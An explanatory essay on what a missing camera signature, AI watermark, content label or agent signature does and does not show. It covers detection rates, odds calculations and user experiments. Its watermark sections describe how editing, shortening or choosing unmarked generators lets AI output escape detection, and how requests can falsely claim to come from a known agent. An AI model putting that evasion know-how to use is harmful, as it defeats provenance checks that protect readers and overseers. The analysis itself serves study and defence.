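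PetaPixel argues that once every real photo has a signature, nobody will need AI labels, because "if an image doesn't have the C2PA tag, then it shouldn't be trusted." Goedecke agrees with the goal but thinks C2PA will be useful only after every camera and phone signs by default and every social media company keeps the records. He expects both to take many years and probably new laws.

The first step of the argument is sound, and by the odds rule it doesn't depend on widespread adoption. Goedecke is too pessimistic about this, but he is right that ordinary viewers learn very little, because they see only a platform's copy.

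The second step is difficult because many real photos will stay unsigned. Suppose every phone sold from tomorrow signed photos by default, and people replaced a quarter of all phones each year, regardless of the phones' age. After five years 76% of phones would sign, and after ten years 94%. Reaching 99% would take about 16 years. These figures don't account for signatures that editors, publishers or platforms remove. Young and colleagues accept that some authentic media will always lack secure provenance, and ask the industry to find ways of displaying credentials that don't discredit such media.

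PetaPixel asked every camera maker why progress on signed provenance was so slow and learned that many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. Ozment and Schechter found that senders and receivers of signed email waited for each other in the same way. Storage is another obstacle for platforms, since Goedecke estimates that a provenance manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file.

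### Certifying a photo from its content

If most real photos will never have a signature, one alternative is to check the image itself. Ordinary deepfake detectors do this, but they are less accurate on newer image generators. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators. The best available detector was 99.5% accurate on generators from 2022 but only 76% accurate on those from 2026. Pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice reduced the accuracy of all twenty to below 2%.

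Their alternative tests whether a known generator could have made the picture. The software works backwards from the picture to the input that would have produced it, runs the generator on that input, and measures how closely the result matches the original. If the match is close, anyone with that generator could have made the picture, so the software gives no verdict. If every generator it tries fails to reproduce the picture, it certifies the picture as authentic relative to those generators. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of generated images are certified by mistake.

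The researchers then tried the method on 3,000 images from Reddit. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of them (37.2%), while generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79 (at most 2.63%). As generators improve, the method can certify fewer real pictures, and the researchers expect this decline to continue.

Assuming the Reddit images are real, the formula for a signature that is present gives how much a certificate lowers the chance that an image is fake. If 37.2% of real images and 1% of fakes pass, a certificate divides the odds of a fake by 37, so a 10% chance drops to about 0.3%. If only 2.63% of real images pass, it divides the odds by 2.6, and the chance drops to about 4%. Both results assume the fake came from one of the tested generators. The method needs full access to a model's internals, so it can't test images against closed models. Each check takes about 12 seconds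 per image and generator on a high-end graphics card, which is practical for a court or newsroom with one disputed picture but not for a social media feed.

Hashmi and colleagues avoid treating a missing certification as a claim that the photo is fake. With the 2024 generators, the software would leave more than 97% of the real photos uncertified, so if a photo had a 10% chance of being fake before the check, a missing certification would raise that chance to no more than about 10.2%.

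## What can you conclude when no AI watermark is found?

Few cameras sign their photos, but the biggest AI companies now watermark images automatically, and some have started on text. A missing AI watermark points the opposite way from a missing camera signature, since it suggests that a person made the item. If a share m of AI output reaches the checker with a watermark she can detect, and almost no human work has one, then

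odds of human origin afterwards = odds before × 1/(1 − m)

At m = 95%, a missing watermark multiplies the odds of human origin by 20. But m can be far lower than you would expect from the number of companies using watermarks, especially for text.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are likely and "sugary" is not. With watermarking on, a secret key and the previous few words determine the pick instead. The model still writes "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can check whether the words in a finished text match it more often than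 chance would explain.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which picks words by a kind of tournament. In a simple one-round version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. When the two draws are different words, the winner scores 1 three times in four. When both draws are the same word, there is nothing to choose between, and it scores 1 only half the time. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the result as

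chance that the chosen word scores 1 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the chance that both draws give the same word. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for human text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99%. The figure is then only 50.5%, and a detector would need more than 600 times as many words like that to collect the same evidence. This is why Anthropic says its watermark is sparser in factual passages and in code, where a different word would often be wrong or break the program.

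### Why a short marked text looks unmarked

An older and simpler scheme makes the effect of length easier to calculate. As BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains, the software uses the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green words slightly more likely. (BLOPIG is the blog of a research group at Oxford.) The detector counts green words. In unmarked text about half should be green, and the z-score measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

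z = (green words − n/2) / (√n/2)

Suppose 64% of the words in a marked text are green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A 25-word passage would then have 16 green words instead of 12.5, so z = 1.4. About one in nine unmarked passages of that length has at least 16 green words by luck. A 400-word passage would have 256 green words instead of 200, so z = 5.6, which almost never happens by luck.

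A detector set to flag at most 1% of unmarked texts would miss about 85% of marked 25-word passages, but fewer than 0.1% of marked 400-word passages. You can therefore conclude almost nothing from finding no watermark in 25 words, even if you know the company marks all its output.

Editing has a similar effect to shortening. Delbianco and colleagues assume that an editor replaces a share δ of the words at random. A word still counts as evidence only if it and the h words before it, which the software used with the key, are all unchanged. The surviving share is

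(1 − δ)^(h + 1)

SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding words to watermark each word, so if someone replaces a quarter of the text, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the signal survives. With the same four-word window, the 400-word passage would drop from z = 5.6 to z = 1.3, slightly below the score of the unedited 25-word passage. A passage with a quarter of its words replaced would need to be about 7,100 words long to reach 5.6 again.

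OpenAI's results for its text watermark, textGrain, show a similar drop. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages when it is set to flag 1% of unmarked ones. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%. OpenAI also tested all 24 official EU languages at the same setting, and detection was best in Spanish and worst in Romanian. If a checker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the text came from a model with textGrain turned on, the table shows how much a negative result should lower that estimate.

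| Text | Marked texts detected | A 50% chance falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 17% |
| 200 tokens, a quarter of words changed | 17% | 46% |
| Spanish, in the language test | 69% | 24% |
| Romanian, in the language test | 42% | 37% |

OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages where detection is poor, and did so in the test for those below 60%.

textGrain's design may also make it harder to detect in edited text. The key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then chooses randomly from that set, because OpenAI wanted more control over how much the answers to one prompt vary. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses very long edited texts of n tokens, in which the share of positions that keep the watermark shrinks as n^(−p) and the uncertainty about each word shrinks as n^(−q). Detection of textGrain is possible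 only if p + q is below 1/2. For two rival designs, p + q/2 has to be below 1/2, which is a looser condition unless q = 0. textGrain is therefore at a disadvantage only when the text becomes more predictable as n grows. OpenAI says that in its own tests, textGrain caught a share of marked samples similar to or higher than SynthID's.

### No watermark from Claude

A negative result is close to its most informative for Claude, because Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit marking by region. ChatGPT's text has no watermark outside the EU, so a negative result from OpenAI's detector is much weaker evidence there that ChatGPT didn't write the text.

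Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nineteen models that watermark text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words. Anthropic started marking in August 2026, so a negative result for a text from 2025 is no evidence about whether Claude wrote it. It began with new models and added the older ones over the following months. The list has no start dates, so a checker can't tell whether a text from that autumn should have a watermark.

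Anthropic warns that the lack of a detected mark "doesn't mean the content wasn't AI-generated or processed". The reasons it gives for why a mark may not be detected include age, settings, very short passages and heavily reworked text.

Some of these misses are arguably correct. The watermark depends on who chose the words, so if Claude translates a person's essay, the whole translation is watermarked, but if Claude only proofreads it, there may be too few changes to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* still warns press officers that a light clean-up could mark a release they wrote themselves. If a person replaces every word of a Claude draft, the watermark disappears, but Anthropic points out that whether the text is still AI-generated is then debatable. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, see this as a flaw, because a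 detector might treat the rewritten text as fully human and hide the AI's part in it.

Most people can't check for Anthropic's watermark, because the company offers detection only as a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some others. Its two explanations of the watermark don't include detection rates, so even people with access would have to measure them before they could work out how much weight to give a negative result.

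Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors return one of three verdicts: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The provider would set separate limits on how often the detector wrongly attributes a text to its model and how often it wrongly clears a marked one. In their simulation, text of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing. The EU's code of practice does not require watermarks on text shorter than that.

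Even a firm "not supported" result would mean only that the text probably lacks one provider's current watermark. Texts without it include human writing, text from other companies' models, output the provider never marked, and output whose watermark somebody removed.

### One detector, one company

Suppose a lecturer thinks there is a 50% chance that an essay came from an AI and, if it did, a 30% chance that the AI was Claude. She runs Anthropic's detector, which we assume catches 90% of Claude's essays and never flags anyone else's, and it finds nothing. The chance that Claude wrote the essay falls from 15% to under 2%, but the chance that some AI wrote it falls only from 50% to 42%. If she could also run other companies' detectors, and all the detectors together covered 80% of the AI use among her students with the same 90% success rate, a full set of negative results would lower the chance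 that an AI wrote the essay to 22%.

Each detector needs its own key. Anthropic says its key can't detect text from another company's model, even if that company also uses watermarks. The same limit applies to images, where the shared name SynthID can mislead people. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID technology, but the European public broadcasters' association, EBU (2026), reports that each company's detector finds only content from that company's own tools.

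Among watermark users with available figures, Google is the largest. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google's SynthID had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025, and over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio a year later. These totals don't show what share of AI images and videos is marked, because nobody knows how many are unmarked.

Nvidia, the Korean company Kakao, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, have also adopted SynthID. Apple (2026) announced that its new Image Playground would add a hidden SynthID watermark to every image it generates. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

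OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's images carry both SynthID and signed Content Credentials, so that one mark may survive if the other is lost. A negative result from checking for both marks should therefore be stronger evidence than a negative result from checking for one, but only slightly stronger for images on social media, where platforms usually remove the credentials.

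Other generators add no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID to make AI-generated images easier to identify* observes that many of the tools behind the AI images online have little incentive to adopt such standards. Consistent watermarking is even harder to achieve with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced a free version of Google's text watermark for these models, but it works as an extra step during generation, so the person running the model decides whether to use it.

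### Missing detectors

In August 2026, laws in the EU and California began requiring many AI companies to offer a public detector. Indicator and WITNESS then checked thirteen companies that appeared to have enough traffic for the Californian law to apply, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video. Seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

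Finding nothing after running every available detector on a picture therefore does little to rule out more than half of these large companies as its source, and nothing to rule out smaller companies or open-weight models. The available detectors can also miss AI images. According to EBU, Meta's detector failed on some of Meta's own images after Reuters cropped them, and Google's missed an AI image when somebody photographed it on a screen.

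There are some good reasons to keep a detector private. As Susser and colleagues point out, most current schemes use the same key to add and detect a watermark, so anyone with the detector itself could put the company's mark on other text. Letting people submit files to a website keeps the key secret, but someone who submits enough of them can learn what escapes detection.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) gives a mathematical design that could allow a safer public detector. The watermark survives a limited number of substitutions, but a forger without the signing key can't make the detector accept a text unless it is close to something the model wrote. Anyone could run such a detector, though it would still recognize only watermarks made with one company's key.

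### Deceivers are not average users

Even if detectors found every watermark, people who want to pass off an AI image as a photograph would have a reason to choose a generator that adds no watermark, or to remove the one it adds. So you can't judge a suspected fake by the share of all AI images that are marked.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI images, 40 are meant to deceive. Of the 960 harmless images, 946 have a detectable mark, but only four of the deceptive ones do, so 95% of the set is marked. We then add 1,000 human-made photographs, none of which has an AI mark.

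| | Before checking | After finding no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless AI | 960 | 14 |
| Deceptive AI | 40 | 36 |
| Chance that an image is AI-made | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that it is deceptive AI | 2.0% | 3.4% |

A missing mark makes it much less likely that the image came from an AI, in line with the 95% figure. But the ratio of human-made photographs to deceptive AI images rises only from 25:1 to about 28:1, a factor of 1.11, because 90% of the deceptive images have no mark either.

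Finding no watermark even slightly raises the chance that the image is deceptive. The check removes nearly all the harmless AI images and hardly any of the deceptive ones, which then make up a larger share of what is left. An editor who relaxed because a picture had no AI watermark would be making a mistake.

The 10% in this example is invented, and the real figure must vary between settings. A student who pastes an essay from a chatbot the night before a deadline probably hasn't thought about watermarks. If 60% of such students' essays had a mark that the lecturer could detect, a negative result would favour "not AI" by 2.5 to 1. The figure is probably lower for professionals running fake-news sites, who will have thought about watermarks. It is also likely to fall as more people start checking, since deceivers then have more reason to switch tools.

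### Could a better watermark fix this?

If someone is determined to deceive you, you probably can't conclude from a missing watermark that they didn't use AI. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered output is still as good as the original, and to keep producing altered versions that each have a reasonable chance of being as good. No watermark can then be guaranteed to withstand every attacker who has realistic computing power and preserves the output's quality, even if the attacker doesn't know the key.

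Both assumptions are plausible for an essay or a picture of a street, where many versions would do equally well. They are less plausible for a long technical argument that the attacker doesn't understand well enough to judge. Better AI tools should make both assumptions easier to satisfy, since the tools can do the judging and altering for the attacker.

Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make every deployed watermark useless. It rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't establish how many people will make the effort to remove a watermark. It does little to lower the 95% in the example, because most users have no reason to remove anything. But it does mean better engineering can't guarantee a high figure for the deceptive part.

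They also describe a separate limit, proved by Sadasivan and colleagues, that applies without any attacker. Let d measure how different AI text is from human text, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one is at most

1/2 + d − d²/2

When d is 0.2, that comes to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A watermark raises d for anyone who has the key, because human writers have no reason to follow the secret pattern, but editing the text lowers d again.

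### Counting AI content in bulk

Susser and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but think people are using watermarks for the wrong job. They compare watermarks to tests of a city's wastewater, which show how far a disease has spread without identifying who is ill. A university could use them to estimate how much of its students' work is AI-generated, then change how it sets assignments instead of accusing individual students. A music service could measure the AI share of each genre and adjust its recommendations or payments.

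The arithmetic supports them to a large extent. If D is the share of AI items that the detector flags and F is the share of human items that it flags by mistake, then

AI share = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

A university might receive 10,000 essays, of which 3,000 were generated by one company's watermarked AI. If students edit these enough that the detector catches only 17% of them, and it also falsely flags 1% of human essays, it will flag 510 AI essays and 70 human ones, or 5.8% of the total. This would be a terrible basis for accusing anyone, since the detector misses five in six AI essays and about one in eight flagged students is innocent. But the formula still gives the correct AI share: (5.8% − 1%) / (17% − 1%) = 30%. With 10,000 essays, random variation would typically shift this estimate by no more than three percentage points.

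This estimate is accurate only if the university knows D. If it used the 80% figure for unedited text, it would estimate an AI share of 6% instead of 30%. If half of the AI essays came from tools that add no watermark, and it didn't allow for that, it would estimate 15%. Not knowing the coverage therefore distorts the estimated total, as well as making a single negative result hard to interpret.

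Changes in the estimate over time can mislead too. If the other half of the students' tools began adding watermarks that the university could detect, its estimate would rise from 15% to 30% even if students used AI no more than before. Something like this could have happened in Europe this autumn, when OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text. Comparing departments in the same month is safer if their students use similar tools and edit about as much. Comparing history with computer science would be unsafe, because code carries a weaker watermark than prose.

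Susser and colleagues argue that watermark detection is largely calibrated from the start, because the same company designs both the watermark and the test. That is true for unedited output from the company's own models, but the university would still need to know how much students edit and which other tools they use. It could find out through an anonymous survey, or by asking volunteers to write some essays with their usual tools and checking how many the detector flags.

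It would also need all the essays or a representative sample, which a university can easily get. Outside researchers studying a music service or a social network would need the company's cooperation, and the company might not want the answer published.

Bulk counting also gives people less reason to remove a watermark if it won't get them punished. That should keep D higher and steadier than individual penalties would, as long as students believe the university won't use the results against them.

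Susser and colleagues also expect a few large companies to produce so much of all AI content that unmarked output from privately run models would hardly affect the total. That is reasonable for estimating volume but fails for estimating deception. A bulk count of the 1,000 AI images above would find 950 of them, but only four of the 40 meant to deceive.

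## What do people assume when a label is missing?

Most people who see a picture online don't know how common marks are, and they guess what a missing label means. In experiments, labelling some items made people trust the unlabelled ones more, but many people also mistook a real photograph for an AI image.

### Warnings on some headlines help the others

The best-known experiments used fact-checkers' warnings instead of AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated, laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a notice on six of the twelve false headlines that fact-checkers disputed them.

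On a scale from 0 to 1, a warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052). But headlines without a warning, both true and false, were rated 0.011 higher (0.005 to 0.018) than in the group that saw no warnings. Pennycook and colleagues call this increase the implied truth effect.

In a second experiment, they asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and stamped "FALSE" in red on three-quarters of the false ones. The stamp cut willingness to share a false headline from 29.8% to 16.1%. Willingness to share false headlines without a stamp rose to 36.2%.

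People were partly right to trust the unmarked headlines more. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning were true, so a missing warning doubled the odds that a headline was true. If we treat people's ratings as probabilities, which is a rough approximation, they multiplied the odds by only about 1.05. That would be the right adjustment if fact-checkers caught 5% of false headlines instead of half.

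Warnings can increase belief in false headlines when people overestimate how many of them fact-checkers catch. Suppose half of all headlines are false, warnings appear on 10% of the false ones, and a reader always believes a warning. If she knows the 10% figure, she gives a headline without a warning a 53% chance of being true, and her average belief in false headlines, including those with warnings, falls from 50% to 47%. If she thinks fact-checkers catch 30%, she gives a headline without a warning a 59% chance, and her average belief in false ones rises to 53%. In this example, warnings increase her average belief in false headlines if she thinks fact-checkers catch more than 20% of them, twice the actual share.

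Real readers also react weakly to the warnings themselves. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase average belief in false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines had one. Based on the effects in their first experiment, the break-even point is nearer a quarter. Both figures rest on the assumption that the implied truth effect is equally strong at every level of coverage, but Pennycook and colleagues point out that it may be weaker if people believe most headlines go unchecked.

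### The same effect with AI labels

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They showed twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics, to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts used real news photos and six used images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. A second group saw three of the six AI images labeled "AI-generated", and a third saw three labeled "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

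The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of images by 0.27 standard deviations (0.13 to 0.42), and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39). The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 (0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth the size of either drop.

Real photos may have received most of the gain, which would make it a benefit. On the scale from 0 to 1, unlabelled real photos gained a statistically significant 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. The study was too small to establish that the two gains differ. Its participants were also young, skilled internet users, with an average age of 31.

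If unlabelled AI images gain 0.019 in credibility, the average for all unlabelled images, labels raise the overall credibility of AI images when they cover fewer than about 17% of them. If the gain is 0.011, that threshold falls to about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images in Indicator's March 2026 audit, which is between the two thresholds, so its labels could be doing slightly more harm than good, or the reverse.

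Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. People also believed labelled posts less, even when the posts were true.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that seeing labels on some political images had almost no overall effect on how authentic people thought unlabelled AI images were. They attribute this to two reactions that cancelled out. The labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic, but they also made people more sceptical of images in general. The balance between these reactions could vary with the audience and the design of the label.

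A single label may not be enough to cause general scepticism. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale, but did not measurably increase readers' concern about online misinformation. Each person saw only one article, so the experiment did not test how a label affects people's perception of the unlabelled items around it.

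### A real picture with a false caption

An AI label describes how a picture was made, and the claim in the post can be true or false either way. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people judge the truth of a claim separately from how its picture was made. They showed 24 posts, mostly taken from fact-checking sites, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had human-made pictures and half had AI images, and in each half six claims were true and six were false.

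The first group saw no labels. The second saw an "AI-Generated" label on all twelve AI images. The third saw the label on only eight of them, and also on four mistakenly labeled human-made pictures. Within each kind of picture, half of the claims were true, so a missing label was no evidence about whether a claim was true.

People still treated a missing label as evidence. The two groups that saw labels believed more false claims illustrated with human-made pictures than the group without labels did (p = 0.002), and fewer true claims illustrated with AI images. Labels did help with false claims that used AI images, which people rejected 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046).

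The mistake matters because people can deceive others without AI. Even if AI labelling were perfect, an old photo of a flood posted as if it were from yesterday would correctly have no label, and more people might then believe the caption.

### No clean test of coverage

None of these experiments varied the share of labelled items while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how high that share must be before people infer something from a missing label. The table compares what a missing label should have meant in three of the studies with how people reacted.

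| Experiment | Items marked | Odds that an unmarked item is true or real should multiply by | Reaction to unmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first | 50% of false headlines | 2 | Perceived accuracy rose by 0.011 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, second | 75% of false headlines | 4 | Willingness to share rose by 6.4 points for false headlines and 3.6 for true ones |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 50% of AI images | 2 | Perceived authenticity rose by 0.019 |
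| Höltervennhoff and colleagues, both labelled groups | 100% or 67% of AI images | 1 (for the truth of the claim) | People believed more false claims with human-made pictures |

Pennycook and colleagues found larger effects in the second experiment, where coverage was higher, but they also used a much more conspicuous warning and asked about sharing instead of accuracy. In the third study, claims with human-made pictures fared about the same whether labels covered all the AI images or two-thirds of them. But the group with lower coverage also saw false labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

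A better experiment would show several groups the same feed with, say, 10%, 50% or 90% of the AI images labelled, and tell half of each group the true percentage. People seem to be poor at estimating this percentage. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled ones, compared with 72% in the group where a third were unlabelled. The question itself may have suggested to people that some images were unlabelled.

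Nobody can say at what level of adoption the public will start to distrust unsigned photos until somebody runs such an experiment. The odds rule gives the level at which people should start to distrust them, but people may do so much earlier, or much later if they trust too much, as receivers did in the laboratory disclosure game.

### Mistaking real photos for fakes

People can also distrust real pictures without good reason. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California. The picture with it was either a news agency's photo, with or without its credit line, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label.

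When the real photo had no credit, 47.2% of the people who saw it said it was AI-generated. The figure for the unlabelled AI image was 45.8%, so people could not tell the two apart. When the real photo had a credit, the figure fell to 42.9%, but with roughly 700 people per group, chance alone could explain that drop.

The missing AI label didn't reassure these readers. They saw only one picture and had not seen labels on others, so they may not have noticed that a label was missing. The question also offered only "yes" and "no", which probably made some people suspect AI who otherwise wouldn't have.

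Such suspicion can hurt an honest publisher. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was real. But some of them may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet.

### The liar's dividend

A politician can exploit these doubts by dismissing real evidence as fake. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five surveys of more than 15,000 Americans. Some participants learned of a politician's real scandal and then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation.

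Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that a false denial of a scandal cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around 32% to 34%, when people had read about the scandal. The denial had no significant effect when they had watched it on video. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain.

Genuine video may soon become easier to dismiss as fake. The Brookings article warns that false claims of deepfakes could work better as people learn more about the technology. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), which reports a newer experiment, found that politicians may indeed be able to discredit genuine recordings by calling them fake. Growing awareness of deepfakes could explain why this result differs from earlier ones, but so could differences between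 the experiments.

A signature on a real recording makes such a denial harder to believe, like a fact-check prepared before the politician speaks. But the more recordings are signed, the easier it is to dismiss an unsigned one. Suppose the public initially gives each genuine recording of a scandal a 10% chance of being fake, and no fake has a misleading signature. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, people can trust those completely, but the odds rule raises the chance for the others to 53%. Averaged over all the genuine recordings, doubt falls from 10% to about 5%, so the liar's dividend shrinks overall, although it becomes much larger for anyone caught in an unsigned recording.

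People doubt genuine recordings much more if they overestimate how many are signed. If they think 90% of such recordings are signed when only 20% are, they will give the unsigned 80% a 53% chance of being fake. Average doubt across all the genuine recordings then rises from 10% to 42%.

A mistake like that is plausible because some kinds of recording are signed more often than others. A politician responding to a leaked video could say that all real news footage is signed these days, and be nearly right about news footage, even though the leaked video is a kind of recording that is rarely signed.

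### Would a "no information" notice help?

People also misread marks that are present. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants who saw provenance displays similar to C2PA's confused the credibility of the media with the credibility of the provenance record. If that confusion is common, people could doubt a genuine photo just because an editing program left one step out of the record.

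One proposed remedy is to put a notice on pictures that have no label, such as "No information about where this picture came from". People could then no longer assume that somebody had checked the picture and cleared it.

The closest evidence comes from a third group in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment. These people saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones, so they could tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. In this group, 16% thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 38% in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps.

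The implied truth effect reversed slightly. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines was 26.9%, compared with 29.8% when no headlines had stamps. For unstamped true headlines, it dropped from about 40% to 35%. An unstamped headline was as likely to be true as any other in the set, so people had become a little too suspicious.

For silence to be neutral, both kinds of mark must be equally common. If a share m of AI images reaches viewers with an AI label and a share s of real photos arrives with a camera signature, then

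odds that an unmarked picture is AI-made = odds before × (1 − m)/(1 − s)

If m and s are both 75%, the odds stay the same, as they did for the headlines. If m is 50% and s is 0.5%, the odds roughly halve, so a notice of "no information" would understate the evidence. For images meant to deceive, m may be only 10%, as in the earlier example. The odds then fall by a tenth, and the notice would be close to the truth.

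A notice saying that an image has no manifest would appear on more than 99% of news images, since only 0.54% had one in IPTC's November crawl. Readers would soon stop noticing it, and those who did notice might take it as a warning. In Germany, the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered perceived authenticity by almost the same amount, which suggests that people react more to the presence of a label than to its wording.

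A platform could avoid much of this by putting the notice in a details panel for ordinary pictures and showing it prominently only when a picture is attributed to a source that has promised to sign everything. None of the experiments described here tested such a notice. A platform should therefore try it first on a small share of users, as Chrome did with its HTTP warning, and measure whether those users believe fewer genuine pictures as well as fewer fakes.

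## What does a missing signature or log entry show about an AI agent's actions?

Suppose an online shop sends a €400 camera to a woman who says she never ordered it. Her AI agent can shop for her, so the agent or a fraudster may have placed the order. The shop can check whether the request carried the agent's signature, and she can check whether the agent's log contains the order.

An unsigned request to a website is normal, because most visitors never sign their requests. But an agent's log is supposed to list everything the agent did, so if an order is missing from it, either the agent didn't place the order or the log is incomplete.

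### How an agent signs a request

To open a web page, a browser or agent sends the site a message called an HTTP request. The request usually includes the name of the software that sent it, but any program can give any name. Sites also look at the sender's IP address, but this doesn't reliably identify the sender because cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them.

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets automated software sign its requests. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They work at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, and at Google. The company running an agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed location on a domain it controls. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address where the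 site can find the public key, and adds a creation time and an expiry time. The site fetches the key, checks the signature, and can then count, limit or block requests from that source.

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature leaves out the page address and the body of the message, so if the shop had kept one, the signature could show that the agent contacted the shop but not that it ordered a camera. Anyone who copied the signature could reuse it at the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

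Sites still have to watch what a signed agent does, because a proven identity doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuous checks on whether verified bots respect each site's stated preferences.

### Who signs, and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, does so by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and Rijo reports that the company advises sites to keep address checks as their main test. Lumar judged in August 2026 that several independent organisations were using the protocol in production but it was still niche on the open web.

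Nobody seems to have published the share of agents' requests that arrive signed. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* gives the nearest figure, an estimate that 80% of AI agents use no identification that a site can verify. DataDome sells protection against bots and doesn't explain how it reached the estimate. It also counts published address lists as verifiable, so by its estimate at most 20% of agents sign.

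Many sites don't check whether a request really comes from the AI agent it names. DataDome sent a request falsely labelled as ChatGPT's to 698,214 sites, and 79.7% let it through without a challenge. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its requests come from, so the sites could have spotted the false label.

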